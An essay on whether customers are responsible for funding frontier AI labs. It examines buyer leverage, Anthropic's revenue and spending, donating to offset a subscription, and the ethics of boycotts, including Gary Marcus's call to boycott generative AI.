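The Pentagon didn't change Anthropic's mind, but it found another supplier almost at once. A firm that wants stricter terms can also try switching, if another lab will offer them. If none will, the firm has to give up either its condition or frontier AI. Losing the Pentagon doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic's sales, which more than doubled in the second quarter. This suggests that labs can stand up to bad customers without losing sales overall, but also that a customer may have little influence over a lab by leaving.

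Hindustan Times reported that when Amodei promised to pace Anthropic's work, he said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". This is the company's claim about itself. The customers Anthropic would have to disappoint are mostly those who want better models sooner.

Governments are an odd case under the official standards. The UN Working Group thinks public buyers have a special opportunity to use their leverage to promote human rights. OECD Watch, which monitors the OECD's standards on behalf of campaign groups, complains that the AI guidance leaves out governments as users and potential "mis-users". The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is hard to discuss without that category.

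A buyer can also use its contract to protect itself from pressure that others put on the seller. Israeli media reported in 2021 that Project Nimbus, the Israeli government's cloud-computing contract with Google and Amazon, bars the two companies from halting service because of boycott pressure. If an AI lab signed a similar term, it would have to keep providing the service even if protesters persuaded its executives to stop.

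### Who can afford to walk away

A threat to leave works only if the buyer can manage without the supplier. The software company Zapier polled 500 American executives in 2026, and 47% said their enterprise would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day, according to ITPro. Zapier's software connects customers to many different AI tools, so it benefits when companies worry about relying on one supplier, and executives may exaggerate. Still, a firm that believes it is this dependent won't bargain very hard.

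Some firms lost access to Anthropic's top models in the summer of 2026, when the company was ordered to block foreign nationals from using them. The only way to comply in time was to switch the models off for everyone, according to Jan Karstens, the technology chief of the software company Avantra. He told ITPro that teams who had planned for losing a supplier barely noticed, while the rest had to scramble. Keeping a second supplier ready, or a free model that is good enough for most tasks, is sensible business, and it also gives a firm leverage because it makes a threat to leave believable.

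Buying through a cloud company adds another obstacle. Cloud marketplaces now bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, up from 11% in 2023, according to the Financial Express. Amazon and Google bill these customers themselves, and in 2025 they kept about 16 cents of each dollar, as Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) calculated. A firm that buys Claude through Amazon may therefore have nobody at Anthropic to negotiate with, and would have to make its demands through Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, supplies its computing power and competes with it. Amazon's stake was worth over $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal, so Amazon has more influence over the lab than almost any customer and much less reason to want it to slow down.

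Suppliers can also end the relationship first. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it intended to end access for Cursor, whose coding tool runs on the labs' models, and proposed November 12 as the cut-off date. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, had bought Cursor. OpenAI was evidently willing to lose a customer to avoid supplying a competitor, and a customer's threat to cancel has little effect on a lab willing to do that.

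A customer's leverage over a fast-growing lab also shrinks each year. In 2025, Anthropic's two largest customers each supplied 12% of its revenue, and losing either could have seriously hurt the company. By September 2026 no customer supplied more than 10%, and the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, about sixteen times what its top five customers had paid it in nine months. It has also promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power, with nearly $70 billion due within a year, so losing large customers would still matter. But a firm that wanted to set conditions would have done better to start in 2025.

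### The employee who has to use it

Most people who use AI at work had no say in buying it. A programmer whose manager tells her to write code with Claude is under some duress, though the threat is only to her job. She didn't choose the supplier or pay the bill, and if she resigned, another programmer would do the same work with the same tool. Blame for the purchase belongs mainly to the people who could have decided otherwise, such as the executive who signed the contract.

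An employee may still control how much her firm spends on her AI use. If a firm pays $10 million a year for 5,000 employees to use AI, each accounts for $2,000, more than eight times the price of a year of ChatGPT Plus. An employee who cancels her own subscription for moral reasons and then leaves several coding agents running all day at the office has probably increased what the labs earn from her. She is as free as any subscriber to use less AI if her manager only cares that the work gets done, but not if he measures her by how much AI she uses.

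Employees also have a kind of leverage that outside customers lack. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 cases in which people challenged the use of AI, and found that unions, professional bodies and groups of employees often acted before anyone had been harmed, through boycotts, collective action and dissent inside the company. Google employees' protests halted its contracts for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Others at Google opposed Project Nimbus. The study chose well-documented cases, so it can't show how often such protests succeed, and it describes many of the successes as partial or reversible. Outcomes depended partly on whether the company had a workable alternative to the system people objected to.

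The OECD wants companies to involve workers and unions when they write their AI policies, and to give staff a way to raise concerns. An employee who is worried about catastrophic risk could use those channels to ask whether her firm has ever asked its AI supplier about it. At most firms the answer is probably no, and she would give up much less by pressing the firm to ask than by resigning.

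## What a dollar of revenue does, and whether a donation can offset it

An employee risks little by asking her firm to question its AI supplier, but a customer who stops paying gives up something useful. Whether that sacrifice achieves anything depends on what the lab would have done with her money, so what matters is the effect of the marginal dollar, meaning one additional dollar of revenue. People who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about this effect. Some think the marginal dollar goes towards a larger model, while others think it only makes the lab's shareholders slightly richer.

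### Why the money might change nothing

In the online debate that produced the comparison with the murderer's restaurant, another commenter defended paying for ChatGPT by arguing that the big AI companies aren't short of money. If OpenAI needed another billion dollars, the commenter wrote, it would sell a billion dollars' worth of stock. A $20 subscription might make investors willing to pay slightly more for that stock, but in the commenter's view this would only help existing shareholders.

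Suppose a lab worth $100 billion has decided to spend $10 billion on a new model. If it has no revenue, it sells $10 billion of new shares, and the new investors own 10/110 of the company, or 9.1%. If customers pay it $1 billion, it sells only $9 billion of shares, and the new investors own 9/109, or 8.3%. The lab spends $10 billion on the model either way, but the customers' money reduces dilution, which is the shrinking of existing owners' stakes when a company issues new shares.

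Anthropic's accounts make this plausible. At the end of June 2026 it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*), more than any company outside banking except Google and Berkshire Hathaway (Understanding AI, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*). Its operating costs in the third quarter were $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At that rate, it could have operated for nearly two years without revenue.

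In November Anthropic raised about $79 billion more by selling shares to the public, and six technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of stock privately. If Anthropic added all of this to what it held in September, it would have about $237 billion. A year of a $20 monthly subscription is roughly one billionth of that.

The commenter allowed that customers' money might matter if a boycott or a customer were big enough, so the firm that spends $10 million a year can't rely on the argument as easily as the subscriber can.

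### What customers have already paid for

thezvi thinks Anthropic has spent very little money, because it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. But Anthropic trained several generations of Claude in those years, and somebody paid for them. Most of the money came from customers.

An operating loss is the amount by which the cost of running a business exceeds its revenue, so adding the two together gives the total cost. With the figures in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*, in billions of dollars, the share of costs that revenue covered was:

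First half of 2025: 1.163 / (1.163 + 2.135) = 35%

First half of 2026: 16.286 / (16.286 + 0.693) = 96%

The same calculation works for other periods with the annual figures from Financial Express and the third-quarter figures from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Share of costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
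| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million | 7% |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2,980 million | 11% |
| 2025 | $4,585 million | $8,060 million | 36% |
| First half of 2026 | $16,286 million | $693 million | 96% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16,956 million | $567 million | 97% |

Over the whole period, customers covered about three-quarters of Anthropic's operating costs. The $80.7 billion net loss that made headlines in October is a poor guide to that share, because roughly $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge on debts that investors can convert into shares. Those debts became more valuable as the company did, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss even though it spent no money.

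OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to accounts leaked to a journalist and cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Its customers therefore covered 38% of its costs, about the same share as at Anthropic that year.

Much of what customers pay funds work other than answering their requests. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. By the article's estimates, it spent at least 36 cents on computing power for training, research and its own use of Claude. The rest went to things like salaries, marketing and cloud companies' fees for reselling Claude.

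These are averages, and someone who believes the dilution argument can accept all of them. Suppose a student's wages pay for his food and his parents pay his rent. If he earns $10 less one week, his parents may send him another $10, and he eats just as well. Similarly, to know whether a lab's spending depends on its customers, we have to know whether its investors would replace lost revenue.

### Whether richer labs spend more

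Lower sales might make investors less willing to fund a lab, because they buy its shares in the hope of future profits and its sales are the best evidence they have of those profits. Some investors lowered their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion after the company showed them financial details, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

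The dilution argument also assumes that a lab decides how much to spend and raises exactly that, so it would sell fewer shares if their price rose. Anthropic did the opposite in November. It had planned to sell about 825 million shares for $70 to $78 each, which would have raised about $61 billion at the middle of that range. When the price rose to $83, selling 736 million shares would have raised the same amount, but the company and its existing shareholders sold about 980 million, according to The Tech Portal, and raised $81.3 billion.

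Anthropic's share sale suggests that investors' enthusiasm affects how much a lab raises, as well as how much of the company its founders keep. If customers' spending contributes to that enthusiasm, it probably has some effect on how much money the lab has to spend. One sale can't settle the matter, though, because Anthropic may not spend the additional $20 billion.

Anthropic has promised to spend $895 billion, about half of it ($447.5 billion) before the end of 2030. Its $237 billion in cash would cover a little over half of the amount due by then, and the rest will have to come from customers or new investors. Anthropic warned that meeting its commitments depends on growing its revenue, according to Outlook Business' *Claude Maker Anthropic Files For IPO, Reveals $417 Bn Commitments*. Understanding AI estimates that annual revenue would need to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to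 recoup the spending.

Customers can influence that spending in two ways. Anthropic usually books computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, so this year's sales are likely to affect how much it orders for 2028. It also sometimes buys more at short notice. In the third quarter, demand for Claude exceeded Anthropic's capacity, and the company rented another $5 billion of computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. The company said this cost significantly more than capacity under its long contracts, so it was evidently willing to pay extra to keep up with demand.

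If revenue fell short instead, Anthropic couldn't easily cut its spending at Google, Amazon or Microsoft, where it owes minimum amounts whether or not it uses the computers. It could cut its spending at SpaceXAI, because either side can end that agreement on 90 days' notice once its initial periods expire in January and March 2027. This is the closest thing in Anthropic's accounts to the butcher's next crate of chickens, but it is far larger. The agreement is worth up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which is what 155 million people would pay for $20 subscriptions.

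Customers' money probably won't change what a frontier lab does in the next few months, but it probably will over the next few years. A lab with $131 billion won't cancel a training run because subscribers leave in March. But it borrows, signs leases and sells shares on the assumption that sales will grow, and it would probably plan to build less if they didn't. The accounts don't show how much less, so an extra dollar of revenue could lead to a few cents of additional spending or more than a dollar.

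### Heavy users, queues and free accounts

Some customers cost a lab more than they pay, so their revenue leaves nothing for other uses. If someone on a $20 monthly plan runs a coding tool all day and uses $60 of computing power a month, the lab loses $40 on her each month, and in that narrow sense she leaves it less money for its next model. We can't tell how common such customers are from Anthropic's average serving cost of 15 cents per dollar of revenue, because about 80% of its revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use.

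Subscribing in the hope of costing a lab more than you pay would be a mistake. Labs limit how much subscribers can use, and heavy users help the company look popular, which matters to investors. A programmer whose subscription loses Anthropic money may come to depend on Claude and persuade her employer to buy it at a price that is profitable for Anthropic.

Anthropic told investors that it has consistently had more demand than it could serve. When computing power is that scarce, another customer uses the capacity if one leaves, and revenue stays the same. Shortages may have been uneven, though. Nolan reports that price cuts in new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and a company has little reason to discount products when demand for all of them exceeds supply. Excess demand is also a reason to rent more computers,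 as Anthropic did, so a new customer may contribute to the next order even if she displaces somebody today.

Some forum users have suggested that paying customers might slow AI development, for example because their requests use computing power that researchers would otherwise have. Anthropic says it runs all its computing power as one shared pool, so this could happen in a busy week. But training, research and internal use still took about two-thirds of the pool in the first half of 2026, and when demand exceeded supply, the company expanded the pool.

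Good sales are at least as likely to speed Anthropic up as to slow it down, because the company believes it must keep releasing better models to attract customers. Revenue could still slow development in some ways. Executives with a profitable product may feel less need to rush the next one, and a richer company can more easily afford delays. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic delayed the initial training of one advanced model by more than a month to protect it better against theft.

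Free users bring in no revenue, and Tom's Hardware estimates that serving them cost Anthropic at most $640 million in the first half of 2026, about 4% of its revenue. A subscriber who switches to the free version therefore reduces the lab's revenue by $240 a year and still costs it a little to serve. But she also adds to the number of users it can report to investors, and the lab may learn something from her conversations. It is unclear whether these benefits outweigh the cost of serving her, so someone who wants to be sure of not helping the lab has to stop using the product.

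### Eight hundredths of a second

In October 2025 a donor to AI safety charities, who also pays for Claude, published a small model on an online forum for estimating how much a customer would have to donate to offset a subscription. The model estimates what fraction of the industry's spending a customer is responsible for, then sets her donation at the same fraction of what it would cost to offset the danger from the whole industry. The calculation doesn't include the probability of a catastrophe.

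For a subscription of $240 a year, the steps are:

1. Multiply $240 by 7 to get $1,680, the amount by which the subscription raises the lab's valuation. Investors typically valued startups at seven times their revenue in 2025. They had valued Anthropic at 36 times, but the model's author put the difference down to hopes for future products.
2. Multiply $1,680 by 10% to get $168, the additional money the lab raises and spends. The author expected companies to raise between 5% and 20% of their valuation.
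3. Divide $168 by $66 billion, the author's estimate of what frontier AI companies would spend in 2026. The result is about 2.5 billionths.
4. Multiply by the 31.5 million seconds in a year. The subscription pays for about 0.08 seconds of the industry's spending.

The $66 billion figure may be a mistake. The author listed about $63 billion of fundraising by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and assumed that it would last 18 months and that these three companies made up half of the industry. That comes to $84 billion a year, which would reduce the result to 0.06 seconds.

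The last step is to estimate the cost of offsetting the danger from a year of spending. The author assumed that AI safety groups spend between $30 million and $100 million a year, and that 10 to 100 times as much would be enough, which puts the full cost between $300 million and $10 billion. Taking 2.5 billionths of that gives an offset of $0.76 to $25 a year, or 0.3 to 11 cents for each dollar of the subscription.

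The author gave the model a range of possible values for each input, rather than the single numbers used in these steps, and had a computer try many combinations. The median result was 6 cents per dollar, and the mean was 87 cents, which would be $17 a month for a $20 subscription.

The mean is more than fourteen times the median because a few combinations of inputs gave extremely high results. If 98 of 100 results were 6 cents and the other two were $40, the median would be 6 cents, but the mean would be 86 cents. A high result requires several unfavorable inputs at once. For example, with a valuation of 36 times revenue, 20% of that valuation raised and spent, and $10 billion needed to offset the danger, the offset is $1.09 per dollar.

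Someone who cares about expected harm should use the mean, because it accounts for unlikely but very large harms. But the mean depends heavily on how high the author let the top guesses go, and those guesses have the least evidence behind them. A customer who thinks the answer is probably 6 cents but gives 87 cents is giving extra in case she has badly underestimated the danger.

The median doesn't support the author's inference that a subscription probably does only a little harm, because a large harm may also be cheap to cancel. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of killing eight billion people, and a subscription would bring it forward by 0.08 seconds. If it happens, each person loses 0.08 seconds, which adds up to about 20 years of life. With a 10% chance, the expected loss is about two years. Hospitals routinely spend far more than $240 to give one patient two more years.

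This calculation has its own problems, since additional money may not speed up research in proportion, and any medical cures would also arrive 0.08 seconds earlier. But it makes it harder to conclude that a subscription is nearly harmless.

### The same sum a year later

Several of the model's inputs are now out of date. At its offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares promised to employees. That was about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion. It raised $107 billion across the public and private sales, about 7% of its valuation, which is within the range the model assumed.

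The estimate of the industry's spending is the most out of date. Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter were running at $70 billion a year, more than the model's 2026 estimate for the whole industry. No comparable figure exists for all the labs. If OpenAI now spends as much as Anthropic and the two account for half of the industry's spending, which is only a guess, the total is $280 billion a year.

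| | October 2025 inputs | Late 2026 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription for a year | $240 | $240 |
| Added to the lab's valuation | $1,680 (7 times) | $5,280 (22 times) |
| Raised and spent | $168 (10%) | $370 (7%) |
| Industry spending in a year | $66 billion | $280 billion |
| Spending the subscription pays for | 0.08 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| Offset if cancelling the danger costs $300 million | $0.76 | $0.40 |
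| Offset if cancelling the danger costs $10 billion | $25 | $13 |

Each subscription now adds more than twice as much spending, but the industry is about four times as large, so a subscriber's share of the industry has halved. These changes matter less than they seem because the estimated cost of canceling the danger is so uncertain. Its upper limit is 33 times its lower limit, the widest range of any input.

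The cost of offsetting the danger has probably risen too if the labs are spending four times as much on building powerful AI. If that cost grew in line with spending, the offset would be between $1.70 and $56 a year, or up to 23 cents per dollar. Progress may also depend less on spending than it used to. Rijo reported that Anthropic told investors it may "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress. If AI is doing more of the research, 0.04 seconds of spending may produce more than 0.04 seconds of progress at last year's pace.

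The model also leaves out the most obvious way a subscription could fund AI development, which is that the lab spends the money. If 85 cents of every dollar is left after serving the customer, a $240 subscription leaves $204. Adding this to the $370 from investors brings the total to $574, or about 0.06 seconds. Under the dilution argument, though, the subscription adds nothing to the lab's spending, so there is nothing to offset. The 7% is the amount Anthropic raised as a share of its valuation, and it doesn't show that adding $100 to that valuation makes the company raise another $7. Budolfson raised the same objection about buying chicken, arguing that one purchase need not have the average effect of all purchases.

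The model is useful for seeing which facts matter. The donation needed to offset a dollar of revenue could be zero if labs spend the same amount whatever their customers do. If they don't, it depends mostly on whether money can make AI safe, and how much that would cost.

### Whether a donation makes up for the payment

After building the model, its author decided to give $1 to AI safety charities for every $1 spent on Claude, because 87 cents wasn't a precise estimate and $1 was a round number. Another forum user planned to spend $480 on ChatGPT over two years and give $240 each to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies AI policy, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of AI. When someone asked why the amounts matched, the user admitted there was no principled reason.

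This is offsetting, which means paying for something harmful and donating to work meant to prevent an equal amount of the same harm. Thomas Foerster (2019), in *Moral Offsetting*, considers whether good acts can make up for bad ones in the way that carbon offsets are supposed to. One of his examples is a meat eater who gives money to an animal welfare charity. Many people find this example uncomfortable because the donation gives some other chicken a better life but does nothing for the one that suffered for the meal.

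In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* (2022), Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity ask a question closer to the AI customer's: whether someone may do one thing that exposes others to too much risk and another that reduces risk by the same amount. They think doing both is sometimes permissible and sometimes not.

The taxi driver who runs red lights illustrates the difference. Suppose he feels guilty and pays for a crossing guard at a school across the city. The city may have no more accidents than before, but the cyclists on his route are in more danger, and they can fairly complain that he is risking their lives to protect other people's children. If he instead pays for guards at the crossings he drives through, and every cyclist there is as safe as if he had stopped at the lights, it is much harder to say whom he has wronged.

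A customer who pays an AI lab and donates to offset the risk helps the same people she endangers, because nearly everyone is at risk from a catastrophe and benefits from work that makes one less likely. Offsetting should therefore be easier to defend for AI than for meat, provided that the donation reduces the risk by at least as much as the payment raises it.

A customer has no way to check that her donation offsets her spending. A person who offsets a flight can at least count the tonnes of carbon in both the emissions and the offset, even if some schemes overstate what they remove. Nobody can say how much a policy briefing reduces the chance of extinction. Many donations to AI safety will achieve nothing, and some could do harm, since research that makes models follow instructions more reliably also makes them easier to sell. A careful donor would therefore give well above the model's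 median estimate.

A customer whose donation fully offsets the effect of her payment might still be complicit. A man who drives the getaway car for a bank robbery and gives his fee to the victims has still helped to rob a bank. On the view that people are to blame only for the difference they make, the customer is not to blame. On Lepora and Goodin's view, she still contributes to what the lab does, so she is an accomplice if the lab is acting wrongly, though she perhaps deserves less blame because she has tried to repair the damage.

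A simpler objection is that if giving $240 to an AI safety charity is good, a subscriber could give the money and cancel her subscription, which would make the world safer still. The donation only makes the two acts together acceptable, but doesn't make paying the lab a good act. That may be enough for someone who would lose a great deal by giving up AI. But half of American users would give up every AI tool for a month for $11.40, and they seem to have little reason not to donate and cancel.

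The donation must also be money she wouldn't otherwise have given. The model's author had donated a lot to AI safety the year before without thinking of subscriptions. If a regular donor labels $240 of her usual giving an offset, she gives no more than she would have anyway.

Some effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with the money they give away, consider offsetting a distraction. They think people should decide how much to give and then donate it to the best cause they can find, whether or not it is related to harms they contributed to. If $240 would do more good buying malaria nets, giving it to AI safety as an offset wastes some of it.

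The ChatGPT subscriber agreed that this was a decent point but replied that a public promise to offset shows other people that someone takes the danger seriously enough to pay for it, which makes it easier for them to act together. One reader wasn't persuaded and said such a pledge would make them think the donor had lost focus on what matters. This seems harsh, because an offset is an improvement for people who would otherwise have done nothing, and they are more common than people who would otherwise have found the best charity.

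### How much money safety work can use

All of these arguments assume that charities can use donations to make AI safer. One critic of the ChatGPT subscriber's plan thought that AI safety research was held back much more by a lack of ideas, talent and infrastructure than by a lack of money. If so, $240 paid to the labs may speed up AI more than $240 donated to researchers speeds up safety. A representative of the Centre for the Governance of AI replied that the centre was short of funds and expected to have to forgo hires and new programmes over the next couple of years. That describes only one organisation at one time, and organisations that rely on donations seldom say they have enough. Still, it suggests that small gifts could have done some good.

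The problem is much worse for large gifts. Consumers worldwide paid about $14.2 billion for AI tools in 2025. If they had all matched their payments dollar for dollar, AI safety groups would have received at least 142 times their annual budget, even on the highest estimate. The groups could not have found enough competent people to fund. The early money would have gone to researchers waiting for a job, and much of the rest to whoever applied fastest. A firm that spends $10 million a year on AI would owe $8.7 million at 87 cents per dollar, at least 9% of the whole field's assumed spending in the model.

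AI safety groups may get more money even without customers' donations. Anthropic recorded $2 billion of charges in the third quarter for a programme that matches its employees' donations. If 5% of that reached AI safety groups, it would equal the highest estimate of the field's yearly spending. With that much more funding in the field, a $240 donation would probably do less good than it would have done in 2025.

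The price of an offset therefore depends on how many other people are buying one. A few hundred subscribers can reasonably hope that their donations will fund work that wouldn't otherwise happen. If tens of millions donated, the price would rise far beyond 87 cents, and most of them might find nothing useful left to fund. Cancelling doesn't have this limit, since each additional person who cancels costs the labs another $240 a year.

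## Whether there is a duty to join a boycott

A boycott, unlike a cancelled subscription, needs many people to stop buying for a shared reason. Radzik (2017), in *Boycotts and the social enforcement of justice*, distinguishes four things boycotters may be doing: trying to force a wrongdoer to change, punishing the wrongdoer, protesting against the wrong, or avoiding complicity in it. She argues that whether a boycott is justified depends on which of these it is and on whether the complaint is reasonable. The same distinction helps show whether anyone has a duty to join.

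### What a boycott is for

Suppose some passengers learn that their taxi driver runs red lights and agree to stop booking him. If they want him to slow down, they have to cost him enough money that he notices, and he has to know what would bring them back. If only three passengers take part and he always has more bookings than he can take, the boycott will fail. People who only want to change his driving then have no reason to join, and would do better to call the police.

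Some customers may want a lab to lose money because it deserves to. The lab doesn't have to change for this to work, but the loss has to be large enough to matter to it. The Prindle Institute's *When Should You Boycott?* concludes that a few friends who can't dent a clothing company's profits should give up the idea that they are punishing it. A lab could deserve punishment even though no AI catastrophe has happened, just as police fine drivers who run red lights without hitting anyone. But boycotters can't control very well whom they punish. The lab's salespeople might lose their jobs before the executives who approved a reckless training run lost anything they would miss.

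A boycott can also express condemnation, even if only a few people join, as long as somebody hears them. The Prindle author thinks this is the better way to understand small boycotts, and points out that the US Supreme Court has treated spending money as a form of speech. But a subscriber who cancels without saying why expresses very little. More than half of paying AI customers leave within a year anyway, so the lab will probably assume she got bored. A letter to the company would express her view more clearly, and she could send it without cancelling.

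The last reason to join is to avoid being complicit oneself. This reason applies even if the boycott fails or there is no boycott, because a customer can stop paying the lab on her own. But it is only as strong as the complicity she avoids, which is probably slight for a $20 subscriber. If she still thinks the lab is doing wrong when the organisers call off the boycott, she has the same reason to stay away.

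Predicting that a boycott will fail is a good argument against joining it to change or punish a lab, but not against joining it to condemn the lab or to have nothing to do with it.

### Whether boycotters are vigilantes

Some philosophers have asked whether people may boycott at all, let alone whether they must. Claudia Mills asked this in the title of a 1996 paper, "Should We Boycott Boycotts?", and in 2012 Waheed Hussain argued that many boycotters act as vigilantes. Stanford CDDRL's *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice?* illustrates the worry that if shoppers may press companies to treat animals better, they may presumably also press pharmacies to stop selling the morning-after pill, or Wal-Mart to stop selling books that offend them.

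Hussain criticises consumers who use their buying power to make other people change their behaviour. He thinks they are helping to decide how society develops, and that anyone who does this should follow democratic standards. Fink and Schubert, in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*, quote his comparison with a rich man who bribes officials to spend more on health care for the poor. The new policy may be an improvement, but the rich man had no right to bring it about that way.

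Hussain would allow such a boycott if it met six conditions, which a boycott over AI risk could meet to different degrees:

1. It must not take away anyone's basic liberties. Cancelling a subscription leaves the lab's staff free to speak, worship and change jobs.
2. It must seek to advance a reasonable idea of the common good. Preventing a catastrophe qualifies, even for people who think one unlikely.
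3. The formal democratic process must not have dealt with the issue already. Boycotters could say that Congress has passed no law on superintelligence. If it debated a ban and voted it down, they would be trying to overturn a democratic decision.
4. Whoever directs the boycott must do so in a representative and deliberative way. A boycott that begins with one person's blog post doesn't meet this condition, though it could if the organisers let supporters debate and vote on the demands.
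5. It must produce standards that a later law could use. "Make AI trustworthy" is too vague, but a demand that outside experts test each model before release would do.
6. It must raise awareness and, if necessary, try to get the issue in front of legislators. Most people who campaign about AI risk want a law anyway.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet because customers don't have equal influence. A firm that spends $10 million a year on AI has as much influence as 42,000 subscribers, while most of the people at risk from a catastrophe buy nothing and so have none. Hussain's argument therefore applies more strongly to large corporate customers than to households. It is also in tension with the UN and OECD standards, under which companies should use their leverage over suppliers. Hussain might reply that governments endorsed those standards, so a company that follows them isn't making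 up its own law.

As Fink and Schubert note, his argument doesn't cover consumers who refuse to buy only to avoid complicity or to express themselves. On Hussain's account, a person who cancels ChatGPT because she wants no part in the AI race isn't a vigilante, but she may become one if she also hopes that cancelling will force OpenAI to slow down.

Fink and Schubert think Hussain's view gives motives too much weight. It implies that a boycotter who violates a supplier's freedom of expression could escape the democratic conditions by ceasing to care about anyone else and shopping only for price and quality, which would hardly be a moral improvement. They also point out that one person's refusal to buy from a multinational changes almost nothing, so it is odd to demand democratic authority for it.

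Hussain asks boycotters to consider the common good but exempts ordinary shoppers, because he thinks ordinary shopping makes many people better off and nobody worse off. Fink and Schubert answer that this isn't true of every purchase, giving the example of one that leads to the pollution of a community's drinking water. An AI subscription could be another. If it adds to the risk of catastrophe, then by Hussain's reasoning even a subscriber who only wants help with her e-mails would have to consider the common good as much as a boycotter does.

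Other philosophers accept the label of vigilante, or something close to it. MacDonald and Barry (2018), in *Ethical Consumerism: A Defense of Market Vigilantism*, treat refusing to buy as one of many ways to improve the world, along with activism, volunteering and giving money. Matsuo (2023) defends a "restrained" vigilantism, and notes the hope that consumers can fill the gaps left when national regulators can't keep up with companies that operate across borders. Hassoun, in *Consumption and Social Change*, thinks people may generally use their purchases to bring about improvements, even undemocratically, if they respect other moral limits. Beck (2018) asks organisers to be transparent and to keep a boycott in proportion to the wrong.

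The charge of vigilantism looks weak against a boycott over AI risk that met Beck's conditions. The labs are also changing society without a vote, and a customer who stops paying them deprives them of nothing they were entitled to. Vigilantism is most objectionable where the police are effective, and the best-known advocate of an AI boycott thinks AI labs face no effective equivalent.

### Gary Marcus's argument

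Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science, has criticized large language models for years. On September 9, 2026, he called for a public boycott. The argument of Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, runs roughly as follows:

1. The frontier labs admit that they are doing something irreversible and very dangerous without the public's consent.
2. They have no serious plan for reducing the danger.
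3. The government won't step in.
4. The public should therefore boycott generative AI, as a last resort, until the labs can show that it is reliable and trustworthy.

For the first two premises, he relies on what people at the labs have written. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had just put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under control. Marcus says Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had been equally candid a few days earlier.

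Marcus doubts that AI will kill everyone, because people are too spread out and too varied, and would fight back. He fears catastrophes such as AI-designed diseases, wars that disinformation starts or makes worse, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure. He also thinks today's models are too unreliable, whereas Hubinger worries about machines that are too capable. Hubinger's admission therefore fits Marcus's case poorly, since it concerns a danger that Marcus mostly doesn't believe in. The prospectus that Anthropic filed the following month would have supported his case better, because it also warns about misuse.

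The second premise became harder to defend within days. Amodei's essay of September 12 set out three steps for slowing the industry, and Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis quickly agreed with him, according to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. But the plan was meant to gain time and didn't explain how to make the models trustworthy, so Marcus could fairly say that the labs still lacked what he was asking for.

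His third premise rests partly on experience. He testified to the Senate in 2023 and came away hopeful, but he says nothing substantial has been put to a vote since, and he considers the White House too close to OpenAI to act. Noahpinion reports that Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of 20 years, while President Trump resisted calls for a slowdown. The draft bill suggests that a boycott wasn't the only thing left to try, though it doesn't prove Marcus wrong. He seems unsure about this himself, since he begins by declaring that the time for a boycott has come and later says only that he leans towards one.

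The three premises, if true, show that a boycott would be justified, but not that it would work or that any particular person must join. Marcus doesn't say how many people it would take. He wants the boycott to last until AI follows instructions consistently, as older, deterministic software does, and he says that large language models have never been trustworthy. A lab might conclude that it could satisfy him only by giving up the technology it sells, in which case the boycott would give it no reason to improve. ANSA's *Gary Marcus, 'boicottare l'IA finché le aziende non la mettono a posto'* (2026) reports that he repeated the call at a university event in Rome in early November, telling citizens not to use AI until the companies had fixed it.

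Marcus expects people to object that slowing American labs is pointless if China carries on, and he proposes making a deal with China. He also quotes the journalist Derek Thompson, who wrote that if labs build something dangerous because they think China will build it anyway, they had better be very sure they are right. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, also wants the United States and China to make AI safety a shared priority. Hyams used to run the job site Indeed and sits on the board of a political group that supports limits on AI.

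Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the US government on AI risk, think a treaty is unrealistic for now. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris says that the Senate would never get as far as ratifying one, and that nobody yet has the technology to verify that China had stopped. He expects the two presidents to negotiate only after an AI disaster has killed people. If he is right, Marcus's answer on China fails just when it is needed. But the objection about China is stronger against a law that binds only American labs than against a boycott of all generative AI, including Chinese products.

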